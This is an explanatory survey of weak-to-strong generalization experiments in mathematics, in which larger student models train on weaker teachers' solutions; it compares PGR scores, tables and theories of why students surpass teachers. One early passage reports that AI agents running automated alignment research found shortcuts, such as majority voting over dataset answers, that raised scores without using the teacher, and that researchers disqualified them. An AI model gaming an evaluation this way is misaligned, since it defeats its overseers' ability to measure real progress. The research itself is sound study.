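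The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base. Each judged whether a solution was correct, a yes/no task like those of Burns and colleagues. The training questions and one test set came from DAPO-Math-17K, a collection of competition problems, and a second test set from AIME 2024 and 2025. Most of the existing methods that the researchers tuned by hand had a PGR of about 0.2.

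Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 developed new methods on a different task, predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer. They worked for 800 hours in total, cost about $18,000, and reached a PGR of 0.97. The researchers then applied two of the best methods to mathematics, where they could adjust the settings but not the methods themselves. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's April announcement of the study, reports PGRs of 0.94 and 0.75 on mathematics. On judging computer code, one method had a PGR of 0.47 and the other had a negative PGR.

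Several of the methods rely heavily on what the student already knows. One of them, which scored 0.78 on the chat task, estimates how often the teacher's labels are wrong and combines them with the untrained student's own opinion. Suppose the student gives a solution an 80% chance of being correct, but the teacher, whose labels are right 60% of the time, marks it wrong. Bayes' rule gives a probability of

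0.8 × 0.4 / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 73%

The student then trains on the 73% instead of the teacher's verdict. The real method also lets the teacher's error rate vary with the question. It resembles Burns and colleagues' technique, which rewards the student for confidently disagreeing with the teacher, and both need a short list of possible answers.

Some of the agents' other entries on mathematics improved their scores without using the teacher. The dataset contained several solutions to each problem, and one agent noticed that the most common final answer was usually right, so a majority vote could label the solutions. Anthropic reports that the researchers detected and disqualified such entries. Wen and colleagues had not expected any of these shortcuts, and the agents found so many on mathematics and code that the team used only the chat task to develop the methods and kept the other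 two for testing.

The shortcuts also worked on the AIME problems, so a high score on the second test set doesn't prove that a method learned from the teacher. The two transferred methods are less suspect because the agents developed them on data without this pattern. Training with scrambled teacher labels would test this more directly. If the PGR stayed near 0.94, the teacher's judgements would have contributed almost nothing.

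The experiment also provides little evidence about whether the student can write correct solutions, because Qwen3-4B-Base never had to solve a problem. A student can learn to recognize correct solutions without being able to produce them. When the researchers tried one of the methods on a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, with chat data, accuracy rose by only 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

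## How the results compare across teachers, problems and ceilings

Three of the papers give exact scores for students trained on all of a smaller model's solutions, both right and wrong. They cover 18 combinations of teacher, student and test, and the student outscored its teacher in 17. The student's score before training is also available for 14 of the combinations, and the student improved on it in only eight of those.

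The table sorts the pairings by test and then by the teacher's accuracy. Scores are percentages. "Gold" marks a ceiling from fine-tuning on gold solutions, and "RL" marks one from reinforcement learning. Asterisks mark scores calculated from published PGRs.

| Test | Teacher | Student | Teacher's score | Student's score | Margin | Untrained student | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Gemma 2B | Llama 2 70B | 25.2 | 29.0 | 3.9 | 56.5 | 72.0 gold |
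| GSM8K | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 70B | 33.8 | 42.4 | 8.6 | 59.1 | 72.0 gold |
| GSM8K | DeepSeek 7B Chat | DeepSeek 67B | 48.4 | 62.4 | 14.0 | not reported | 75.7 gold |
| GSM8K | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 70B | 59.5 | 61.3 | 1.8 | 61.6 | 72.0 gold |
| GSM8K | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Llama 3 70B | 74.8 | 75.2 | 0.4 | not reported | 80.4 gold |
| MATH-500 | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 70B | 4.4* | 5.8* | 1.4 | 13.5 | 17.8* gold |
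| MATH-500 | DeepSeek 7B Chat | DeepSeek 67B | 11.4 | 16.8 | 5.4 | not reported | 19.6 gold |
| MATH-500 | Gemma 2B | Llama 2 70B | 11.6 | 10.0 | −1.6 | 13.5 | 17.8* gold |
| MATH-500 | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 70B | 13.6* | 14.4 | 0.8 | 13.5 | 17.8* gold |
| MATH-500 | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Llama 3 70B | 23.8 | 27.2 | 3.4 | not reported | 33.2 gold |
| MATH-500 | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 32.2 | 52.0 | 19.8 | 60.2 | 80.2 RL |
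| MATH-500 | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 59.0 | 71.2 | 12.2 | 60.2 | 80.2 RL |
| MATH-500 | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 14B | 59.0 | 70.2 | 11.2 | 62.2 | 80.6 RL |
| MATH-500 | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 32B | 59.0 | 70.2 | 11.2 | 60.4 | 82.2 RL |
| MATH-500 | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | 77.8 | 80.0 | 2.2 | 62.2 | 80.6 RL |
| MATH-500 | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 32B | 77.8 | 81.6 | 3.8 | 60.4 | 82.2 RL |
| MATH-500 | Qwen2.5 14B | Qwen2.5 32B | 80.6 | 83.6 | 3.0 | 60.4 | 82.2 RL |
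| OlympicArena | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Llama 3 70B | 11.8 | 12.5 | 0.6 | 8.6 | none |

The untrained scores come from different kinds of prompt. On GSM8K and OlympicArena, the student's prompt included four of the teacher's solutions, while the Qwen2.5 students were given no examples. The 13.5% for Llama 2 70B on MATH is Meta's own figure. GPT-3.5 Turbo is missing because its scores appear only in charts. The Qwen3 students of 2026 are missing because they trained only on correct solutions, or on data whose selection the paper doesn't describe.

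### The teacher's accuracy and the student's

More accurate teachers mostly had more accurate students. The fairest comparisons change only the teacher and keep the student and test the same. In all 11 such comparisons in the table, the student scored higher with the more accurate teacher. In a counterexample outside the table, Qwen2.5-Math-7B learned less from an ordinary 32B model than from a slightly less accurate 1.5B model trained for reasoning.

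The student's margin over its teacher does not follow this pattern. On GSM8K it ranges from 0.4 to 14.0 points and is largest for DeepSeek, whose teacher is in the middle of the accuracy range. This is partly because the best teachers left little room for improvement. But the PGR, which adjusts for that room, also peaks in the middle. From the least to the most accurate teacher, it is 8%, 22%, 51%, 15% and 7%.

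Five pairings are too few to establish this shape. The peak comes from a single student, whose training recipe also differed from Llama 2 70B's. The PGR for Llama 3 is too uncertain to rank, since a change of one standard error in the student's score moves the PGR by 21 percentage points.

The Qwen2.5 results on MATH show that a student's final margin over its teacher can be a misleading measure of how much training helped. The margin falls from 19.8 points with the 0.5B teacher, the least accurate, to between 2 and 4 with the 7B and 14B teachers. But Qwen2.5-Math-7B was already 28 points ahead of the 0.5B teacher before training, so training reduced its lead by 8 points. The 14B student started 15.6 points behind its 7B teacher and finished 2.2 points ahead, a gain of almost 18 points.

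### Fifty-five pairings with reasoning models

In a much larger comparison, *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) found only a weak link between the accuracy of teachers and that of their students. (This is a different group from the Yang and colleagues who trained Llama 2 70B.) The study paired 11 reasoning models of 4 to 671 billion parameters with five students of 3 to 14 billion parameters that had only been pretrained. Each teacher wrote long solutions to the same 5,000 competition problems. For each pairing, the student trained on all of the teacher's solutions, right or wrong. To reduce noise, every teacher wrote three sets of solutions, and the results were averaged. The final score is the mean of four tests: AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC 2023 and MATH-500.

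Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely the ranking of teachers by their own accuracy matches their ranking by their students' accuracy. It is 1 if the two orders are the same and 0 if they are unrelated. It was 0.49 for Qwen3 14B, 0.34 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.23 for Qwen3 4B, 0.13 for Qwen2.5 7B and about zero for Qwen2.5 3B, with an average of 0.23. With only 11 teachers, two unrelated rankings would give a correlation beyond ±0.6 about one time in twenty, so none of these values is clearly different from zero. The teacher's size didn't help predict student accuracy either, with an average correlation of 0.01.

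This is compatible with the 11 comparisons in the first table, because the new teachers were all good. They scored between 71.0% and 92.3% on the tests and solved 78% to 86% of the training problems, while the teachers in the first table scored between 4.4% and 80.6% on MATH-500. When every teacher is right about four times in five, other differences between their solutions can easily matter more than accuracy. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, scored 88.3%, but all five students did worse with it than with any other teacher except Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus. Its solutions were also the shortest, averaging about 2,550 tokens. Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus averaged about 3,640, while eight of the other nine teachers averaged between 8,800 and 13,100. Across all the teachers, solution length predicted the student's score better than the teacher's accuracy did, with an average correlation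 of 0.53.

Yang, Lai and colleagues propose a better predictor, the rank-surprisal ratio, which needs no answer key. They run the untrained student on a teacher's solution and record two numbers for each token. The surprisal is −log p, where p is the student's probability for the token. The rank is the token's place in the student's list of likely next tokens, with 1 for the likeliest. The ratio for a solution is

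(sum of the ranks, each capped at 100) / (sum of the surprisals)

If the student ranks a token second and gives it a probability of 10%, the token adds 2 to the top of the fraction and 2.3 to the bottom. A near-certain token adds 1 and about 0, and a very unlikely one might add 100 and 9. A low ratio therefore indicates a solution that the student would probably not have written, but whose tokens still rank high among its predictions.

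Teachers with lower ratios had better students, with an average correlation of 0.86 (ignoring the sign) when the cap was 100. That figure is probably somewhat too high, because the correlation falls to 0.70 with a cap of 50 and 0.82 with a cap of 500, and the choice of 100 wasn't tested on a separate group of students. But the ratio also worked for picking individual solutions. Qwen3 14B scored 78.6% after training on the lowest-ratio solution to each problem, compared with 70.2% after training on randomly chosen solutions and 77.4% after training on solutions from its best single teacher.

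The teacher was smaller than the student in four of the 55 pairings. Three of those pairings used the same teacher, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning model that scored 87.3%. The table compares it with DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters and scored 91.1%.

| Student | Score with the 4B teacher | Score with DeepSeek-R1 | Score with the best teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 76.8 | 77.1 | 77.4 |
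| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.2 | 28.1 | 28.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 51.8 | 47.3 | 52.0 |

The small teacher was as useful as any of the large ones. In the fourth pairing, Qwen3 14B scored 74.6% with an 8B teacher. None of the 55 students outperformed its teacher. The closest was Qwen3 14B, which finished 2.2 points behind a 24B teacher. The 4B teacher was smaller than its students but far more accurate than any of them were after training. Yang, Lai and colleagues give no scores from before training, so their results don't show how much each student gained.

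### Harder questions and fewer correct solutions

There are two possible reasons why student models of Llama 2's generation gained little on MATH. One is that hard questions leave the student with few correct solutions to learn from. Gemma, for example, solved only 644 of its 6,000 training problems. The other is that the difficulty of the questions may itself limit the gains, even when most of the solutions are correct.

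In the first table, students did about as well on MATH as on GSM8K, or better, when their teachers were similarly accurate, so there is no sign that difficulty itself was the obstacle. Gemma solved 25.2% of GSM8K and its student gained 3.9 points on it, while Llama 3 8B Instruct solved 23.8% of MATH and its student gained 3.4. Mistral solved 59.5% of GSM8K and its student gained 1.8 points, while the 1.5B Qwen2.5 teacher solved 59.0% of MATH and its three students finished 11 to 12 points ahead. These matches are rough because the models differ in age and training, and the Qwen2.5 models had probably seen many of the MATH problems.

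A better comparison is to train two copies of the same student, one on all of a teacher's solutions and the other on only those with the right final answer. The difference between their scores is roughly how much the wrong solutions lower performance.

| Teacher's score | Test | Teacher | Gain from removing wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25.2% | GSM8K | Gemma 2B | 17.4 points |
| 32.2% | MATH-500 | Qwen2.5 0.5B | 17.2 points |
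| 33.8% | GSM8K | Llama 2 7B | 11.8 points |
| 59.0% | MATH-500 | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 5.8 to 7.8 points |
| 59.5% | GSM8K | Mistral 7B | 6.2 points |
| 77.8% | MATH-500 | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.8 points |
| 80.6% | MATH-500 | Qwen2.5 14B | 0.2 points |

The gain shrinks as the teacher improves, and teachers of similar accuracy produce similar gains on the two tests. An experiment by Yang, Lai and colleagues matches the results at the bottom of the table. About four in five of their solutions were correct, and when they discarded the wrong ones before choosing by rank-surprisal ratio, the average score of their five students fell from 51.3% to 50.7%.

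Llama 2 70B's results on MATH don't fit in this table because its ceiling there was so low. Removing wrong solutions gained 5.6 points with Gemma and 2.2 with Mistral, but each gain was about two thirds or more of the distance to the ceiling. So most of the shortfall on MATH came from wrong solutions, and hard questions did harm mainly by making wrong solutions more common.

DeepSeek is a partial exception. Its 7B teacher was no better on MATH than the Gemma teacher, but its 67B student gained 5.4 points, while Gemma's student lost 1.6. The two students differ in pretraining and recipe, and nobody has tested which difference matters.

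### Passing the teacher and passing the untrained student

A student that outperforms its teacher before training can get worse during training and still outperform it. With four examples in its prompt, Llama 2 70B led Gemma by 31 points on GSM8K. After training on Gemma's solutions, it led by 4. This still counts as weak-to-strong generalization by the usual definition, because the student scored higher than its teacher.

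The 14 pairings with an untrained baseline divide as follows.

| Outcome | Pairings |
|---|---|
| Student passed both its teacher and its own untrained score | Six of the seven Qwen2.5 pairings; Mistral on MATH; Llama 3 on OlympicArena |
| Student passed only its teacher | All three Llama 2 70B pairings on GSM8K; Llama 2 7B on MATH; the 0.5B Qwen2.5 teacher |
| Student passed neither | Gemma on MATH |

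Two of these results are too close to the untrained score to show whether training helped or hurt. Mistral's student scored 0.2 points lower than it did before training on GSM8K and 0.9 points higher on MATH. Including GPT-3.5 Turbo would add six pairings in which training did not improve the model.

The gains also depend on how the untrained student was tested. All six clear gains on MATH came from Qwen2.5 students whose untrained scores were measured without worked examples and may be too low. When the untrained student was given examples, naive fine-tuning produced a gain only on OlympicArena, where the examples had brought out little of the student's ability. There is therefore much broader evidence that students outperform their teachers than that fine-tuning on a weaker teacher's solutions improves on a good prompt.

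### What the ceilings measure

Yang and colleagues describe the gold-trained ceiling as the upper limit of what the student can achieve with its half of the data, but it is more precisely the score from one set of solutions and one training recipe. The gold solutions in GSM8K and MATH are short, and people wrote them for human readers, who can fill in skipped steps. A model that learns to write equally short solutions may do worse than if it showed more of its work.

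For example, Llama 3 70B's gold-trained ceilings were far below the scores of Meta's chat version (50.4% on MATH and 93.0% on GSM8K). The next table shows the PGRs from *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* recalculated with Meta's scores as the ceilings. "Best" means the highest score after filtering and relabelling.

| Test and student | Accuracy | PGR with gold-trained ceiling | PGR with Meta's chat model as ceiling |
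|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, naive | 75.2% | 7% | 2% |
| GSM8K, best | 81.5% | 121% | 37% |
| MATH, naive | 27.2% | 36% | 13% |
| MATH, best | 35.2% | 121% | 43% |

This ceiling is demanding because Meta trained its chat model more extensively, and Meta also measured the 8B teacher about 6 points higher on MATH than Shi and colleagues did. But even if the chat model's MATH score were 6 points lower, the best student would have recovered only 56% of the gap. A student with a PGR of 121% may therefore show only about half of what its pretraining makes possible.

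The reinforcement-learning ceiling that Yuan and colleagues used measures how far a student gets by practising with an answer key. The student writes its own solutions, so no one else's writing style limits it, but the result still depends on the algorithm and the length of training. No student in the table was measured against both kinds of ceiling, so an RGR of 58% can't be compared with a PGR of 58%. The Qwen2.5 students' higher RGRs don't show whether they learned more than the Llama or DeepSeek students.

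### Fractions above 100%

A PGR or RGR above 100% means only that the student beat its ceiling, sometimes by a few test problems. The extreme case is the 32B Qwen2.5 student's RGR of 187.5% with the 14B teacher:

(83.6 − 80.6) / (82.2 − 80.6) = 3.0 / 1.6

The 1.6-point gap is 8 problems, so each additional correct answer adds 12.5 percentage points to the RGR. The last column below shows how much one standard error in the student's score changes the RGR.

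| Teacher and student | Test | Gap between teacher and ceiling | PGR or RGR | Shift from one standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B Chat, 67B | GSM8K | 27.3 points | 51% | 5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, Math-7B | MATH-500 | 21.2 points | 58% | 10 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, 70B | GSM8K | 5.6 points | 7% | 21 |
| Mistral 7B, Llama 2 70B | MATH-500 | 4.2 points | 19% | 37 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, 14B | MATH-500 | 2.8 points | 79% | 64 |
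| Qwen2.5 14B, 32B | MATH-500 | 1.6 points | 188% | 103 |

The 32B student's RGR would be 84% if its score were one standard error lower and 291% if it were one standard error higher. The teacher's score and the ceiling are also uncertain, and the 8-problem gap between them is small enough that the true gap could be zero.

The RGR can also exceed 100% when the student did badly, because both differences in the fraction are negative, as on GPQA. On the 40 AMC problems, the 7B Qwen2.5 teacher solved 26, the 14B student trained on its solutions solved 23, and the same student trained with reinforcement learning solved 24. The student trained on the teacher's solutions did worse than both, but its RGR is −3 / −2, or 150%. Yuan and colleagues report an average RGR of 52.6% for this pair over five tests, including AMC. Without AMC, the average would be 28.3%.

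The DeepSeek experiments, which included a test on 5,000 MATH problems, provide better evidence of students beating a ceiling. After filtering and relabelling, three of the ten students that Shi and colleagues retested there had a PGR above 100%. The best scored 21.3%, compared with 20.12% for the gold-trained student, a lead of 59 problems or about two standard errors by Wang's rule. Since it is the highest of ten scores, some of the lead is probably luck. The other two students were ahead by 39 and 19 problems, so the safer conclusion is that selected model-written solutions were about as good for training as the gold ones.

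## Why a student can outdo the solutions it was trained on

A student that matched its teacher's predictions exactly would get its teacher's score. Researchers have offered four main explanations for why students so often do better. The student may average out the teacher's errors, correct them with the help of similar questions, or be unable to learn some of them. Or it may already be able to solve the problems, and the solutions only have to bring out that ability. More than one explanation can be true at once.

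All the theorems below concern classification, where the output is one choice from a fixed list, or regression, where it is a number. None covers multi-step solutions, where an early mistake affects everything after it. Applying the theorems to mathematics is therefore an extrapolation.

### Averaging of errors

Suppose a teacher attempts the roommates problem many times and gets the right answer, 25, in 40% of its attempts. A student learns the teacher's answer probabilities and always gives the most likely answer. If the teacher's other attempts are split evenly among twelve wrong answers, at 5% each, the student always answers 25. But if the teacher overlooks the word "twice" in every wrong attempt and answers 15, then 15 has a probability of 60%. The student is then always wrong, even though the teacher is still right 40% of the time.

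Most models sample their output with some randomness, which depends on a setting called the temperature, T. At T = 1, the model samples in proportion to its probabilities. At other temperatures, it first raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales. The table gives the student's chance of answering 25.

| Temperature | Errors scatter over twelve answers | All errors end in 15 |
|---|---|---|
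| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 99.7% | 16% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, proved a general version. A model that learns the mixture of its sources perfectly and samples in proportion can't beat the best of them, because its expected score is the average of theirs. At a low enough temperature, it can beat the best source if its most likely output is better than that source. They tested this by training small models on human chess games. The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500 when the temperature was close to zero. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outplay the players it learned from, which they attributed to less diverse data. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, also found that diverse data helped a model outdo the simulated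 experts that produced the data. A math student with a single teacher gets less of this diversity.

Several of the math experiments gave the student only one solution per question, so it never saw how the teacher's answers to that question varied. Yuan and colleagues had the teacher write its most probable solution and then tested the students at a temperature of 0.6, the reverse of what the theorem requires. Any averaging in these experiments must have happened across questions. If a teacher handles the word "twice" correctly in seven questions out of ten, the student sees the right treatment more often than the wrong one and may adopt it everywhere, but if the teacher overlooks the word in six out of ten, the student may adopt the mistake.

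Written solutions add a complication, because the most likely solution may not end in the most likely answer. Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 25. Four solutions reach it, each with a different opening and a probability of 10%. One wrong solution has a probability of 15% and gives the answer 15, and the rest are spread across many other answers. The most likely answer is 25, with a total probability of 40%, but a student that always writes the most likely opening will write the wrong solution.

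The self-consistency filter gives mixed evidence on whether a student averages out its teacher's errors. On GSM8K, the filter's loosest setting did little more than replace the teacher's single answer with the most common of ten, but the Llama 3 student scored 4 points higher than with naive fine-tuning. This is consistent with the teacher's errors being scattered enough for a vote to remove many of them. However, the naively fine-tuned student scored only 0.4 points above its teacher. If it had averaged out the errors across questions by itself, the vote should have added less.

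### Correction by similar questions

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) explains how training on some questions can help a student answer others. In their setup, the teacher labels some examples correctly and some incorrectly, and leaves others blank. The student can correct the wrong labels and extend the right ones to the examples the teacher left blank.

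Both effects depend on neighbors, meaning examples (such as paraphrases) so similar that the student tends to treat them the same way. Suppose the training set has ten rewordings of the roommates problem and the teacher gets nine right. A student that treats all ten alike can't copy the one mistake without disagreeing with the teacher on the other nine, so training favors the right answer for all ten. The student will also get an eleventh rewording right, even if the teacher couldn't answer it. If the teacher gets eight of the ten wrong, treating them alike hurts the student, so the theorem assumes that fewer than half of the labels in each class are wrong.

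A number c measures how closely the right and wrong labels are connected. If a large enough group makes up a share s of the correctly labelled examples, its neighbours must include more than c × s of the incorrectly labelled ones. For a student that treats all neighbours alike, the bound is

student's error ≤ disagreement with teacher + teacher's error × (1 − 1.5c)

If the teacher is wrong on 20% of examples, the student disagrees with it on 20%, and c is 0.8, then the student's error is at most 20% − 4% = 16%.

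Lang and colleagues tested the theory on film reviews. Their teacher was a rule that labels a review positive if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" occurs more often, and gives no label if they occur equally often. The student was a simple classifier built on a pretrained model's representation of the text. The student's errors below are the highest from five runs, and the bounds come from a tighter version of the formula.

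| Reviews | Teacher's error | c | Bound on student's error | Student's error | Student's error where the teacher gave no label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 0.85 | 5% | 4% | 16% |
| Positive | 33% | 0.50 | 37% | 35% | 29% |

The student corrected most of the teacher's mistakes on negative reviews. It made no net improvement on positive reviews, where the teacher was wrong more often and the connection was weaker. It did much better than guessing on the reviews without labels. A student that only counted words could have reproduced the rule perfectly and learned nothing more, so correction depends on which texts the student already represents as similar.

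In mathematics, this theory predicts that wrong solutions do little harm when they are a minority but a lot when they are the majority. The gains from removing wrong solutions fit this prediction well, shrinking from 17 points with inaccurate teachers to under 1 with accurate ones.

The students that Yuan and colleagues trained only on wrong solutions fit the theory less well. The 7B student gained 10 points on MATH-500 even though its training set had no right final answers to correct the wrong ones. The theory might still apply to individual steps, since many steps in a wrong solution are sound, but nobody has worked out what counts as a neighbour of a step.

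### Errors the student cannot learn

In *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) assume that a student can represent only certain functions. Training picks the one closest to the teacher's answers, and the misfit is the squared distance that remains between the two.

The student in this example can represent only straight lines. If Bob has b roommates, John has 2b + 5, so the right answers for b = 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 7, 9, 11 and 13. The errors in the table are mean squared errors.

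| Teacher's answers | Teacher's error | Misfit | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 6, 8, 16 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 6.7, 8.4, 10.1, 11.8 | 0.675 | 0 | 0.675 |
| 9.7, 5.4, 7.1, 14.8 | 9.675 | 9 | 0.675 |

The first teacher's answers are each off by 3, some too high and some too low, in a pattern no straight line can fit. The line closest to them is 2b + 5, the correct rule, so the student makes no errors. The second teacher uses 1.7b + 5, which is a straight line, so the student copies it exactly. The third teacher makes both mistakes, and the student learns only the second.

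Charikar and colleagues proved that

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

This holds if the student can represent the truth and its set of functions is convex, meaning that it can represent any blend of two functions in the set. The proof is a version of Pythagoras's theorem. Suppose the student's functions form a flat surface that contains the truth, and the teacher is a point above it. Training moves the student to the point directly below the teacher. The lines from there to the teacher and to the truth meet at a right angle, so the teacher's squared distance from the truth is the sum of the student's squared distances from the teacher and from the truth. If the convex set has edges, the angle can be wider, so the formula is an inequality. The inconsistency result of Somerstep and colleagues is compatible with this because their student can represent the teacher's bias.

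In experiments on predicting properties of molecules, such as solubility, the gain was close to the misfit. But when Charikar and colleagues made the better model the teacher in a simulation, the misfit matched the student's loss of accuracy. Disagreement with the teacher is therefore a good sign only when the student already has the better representation. Charikar and colleagues' proof uses squared error. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025) extended it to cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*. They also replaced the convexity condition, which they expect most real models to break, with blends of several students.

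A 70-billion-parameter model can probably memorise 7,000 solutions, including their mistakes, so an error it "cannot learn" must mean one it doesn't learn in a short training run. The formula predicts that a student never does worse than its teacher, which fits the results: the student scored higher in 17 of 18 pairings, and the gap in the other was small enough to be due to chance.

In the GSM8K experiment with matched solutions, Llama 2 70B scored 16 points higher after training on its own selected solutions than after training on Gemma's. The formula can't explain this difference, because both sets had the same questions and final answers, and therefore the same errors in the answers.

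### Equally accurate teachers with different students

A teacher's accuracy is an unreliable guide to its usefulness if the student inherits only some of the teacher's errors. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) gives an example with two sets of two teachers. The student can't fully represent the truth, so it has an error of 2 even when trained on correct labels. It also inherits any teacher error that it can represent.

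| Set | Teacher's error | Can the student represent it? | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | No | 2 + 0 = 2 |
| First | 2 | Yes | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| Second | 8 | Yes | 2 + 8 = 10 |
| Second | 2 | No | 2 + 0 = 2 |

The teachers' average error is 5 in both sets, but the students' average error is 3 in the first and 6 in the second. In the first set, the less accurate teacher has the better student. In the second, the students are worse than their teachers on average. The formula of Charikar and colleagues rules this out only for a student that can represent the truth.

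Without an answer key, a supervisor can't tell whether training on a teacher's answers will raise or lower the error. Li and Cai construct two cases in which the teacher gives exactly the same answers but the truth is different. Training raises the error from 3.25 to 4.25 in one case and lowers it from 11.25 to 8.25 in the other. A few correct answers can be enough to tell the cases apart. With m teachers and n correct answers, the expected extra error from weighting the teachers imperfectly is at most proportional to (m − 1)/n, however complex the student is.

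These results assume squared error and a student whose predictions depend linearly on its training labels, and all the experiments use synthetic data. Some math results look similar. A 1.5B teacher trained for reasoning produced a better student than an ordinary 32B teacher of about the same accuracy, and across 55 pairings of reasoning models, the teacher's accuracy was a poor predictor of the student's. But it was a good predictor in the 11 comparisons on GSM8K and MATH, where the teachers' accuracy varied widely.

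### Elicitation

The elicitation explanation is that the student's ability comes from pretraining and that it learns little mathematics from the teacher's solutions. Instead, they show the student what format to use, how far to break a problem down and how long to continue. Yang and colleagues define a strong model as one that often has the knowledge and skill for a task, but in which these have not yet been fully brought out. Elicitation would explain why a student trained on bare answers did so badly, and why even random rewards raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. It also predicts that a chat model such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, which already sets out its steps, will gain little from imitating the solutions.

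*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much pretraining a student needs to outdo its teacher. The students were 154 copies of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, saved at different stages of pretraining, and the teachers were 1-billion-parameter models from the same families. The task was to predict which chatbot reply people would find more helpful or harmless. Early copies, including roughly the first 15 of Pythia, failed to beat the teacher. Later copies beat it, but their accuracy levelled off and fluctuated as pretraining continued. The students that did best were those whose internal activations separated good replies from bad ones before fine-tuning.

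Their theory reduces learning to a search for one direction in a space with many dimensions. A student that starts in a random direction is almost at right angles to the true one. On hard tasks, with a number of examples proportional to the number of dimensions, it learns almost nothing, even from correct labels. If pretraining has left the student close enough to the true direction, training on the teacher's labels brings it closer until the teacher's bias prevents further progress. The proof guarantees this only for students that start within 0.6 to 6.1 degrees of the true direction, but in simulations it worked from up to about 50 degrees away. In simulated runs of 2,000 updates, students that started close enough soon passed the teacher and then drifted slowly back toward its level, so a longer run can undo the gain.

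Yao and colleagues leave mathematics to future work, and their results don't show that elicitation is the mechanism. An early checkpoint of a 7B model may simply be worse than its 1B teacher. Correction would also fail early in pretraining, because a student needs pretraining to recognise that two questions are alike.

In mathematics, the 10-point gain from training on wrong solutions alone is the clearest result in favor of elicitation, since solutions with wrong answers can still show a student how to work through a problem. The results with the 0.5B Qwen2.5 teacher are hard to reconcile with elicitation. The same 7B student scored 17 points lower after training on all of that teacher's solutions than after training on only the correct ones. Both sets came from one model and presumably looked much alike, so if the student had picked up only the format, the wrong answers should not have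 lowered its score so much.

### An experiment to separate elicitation from correction

Training only on wrong solutions comes close to separating the two, but selecting solutions by their final answer also changes which questions remain, and the wrong solutions still contain many right steps. A cleaner experiment would control the mistakes directly:

1. Write families of new problems, each with one tempting mistake, such as overlooking "twice".
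2. Produce right and mistaken solutions from templates, so that they have the same layout and length.
3. Assign families at random to have 20% or 80% mistaken solutions, and leave some families out of training.
4. Add a family with an invented operation, for example a ◇ b = 2a + b, and never state the definition. A right solution gives 3 ◇ 4 = 10, and a mistaken one gives 3 ◇ 4 = 7.
5. Test the student on new questions from every family, before and after training.

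The two explanations predict different results.

| Family | If only elicitation is at work | If only correction is at work |
|---|---|---|
| Left out of training | Same gain as the other ordinary families | No gain |
| 20% of solutions mistaken | Same gain as the families left out | More than 80% right |
| 80% of solutions mistaken | Same gain as the families left out | Mostly the taught mistake |
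| Invented operation, 20% mistaken | Almost none right | More than 80% right |

If both contribute, the gain on the families left out of training estimates the effect of elicitation. Comparing the families with different shares of mistakes then shows how much the content of the solutions adds to or subtracts from that gain. This design can't distinguish correction from averaging across questions, because both would produce the same pattern. The invented operation is the most decisive test, because pretraining can't have supplied its definition. A student that reproduced the teacher's mix of correct and mistaken solutions would get about 80% of those questions right, and elicitation could not explain a score well above that.
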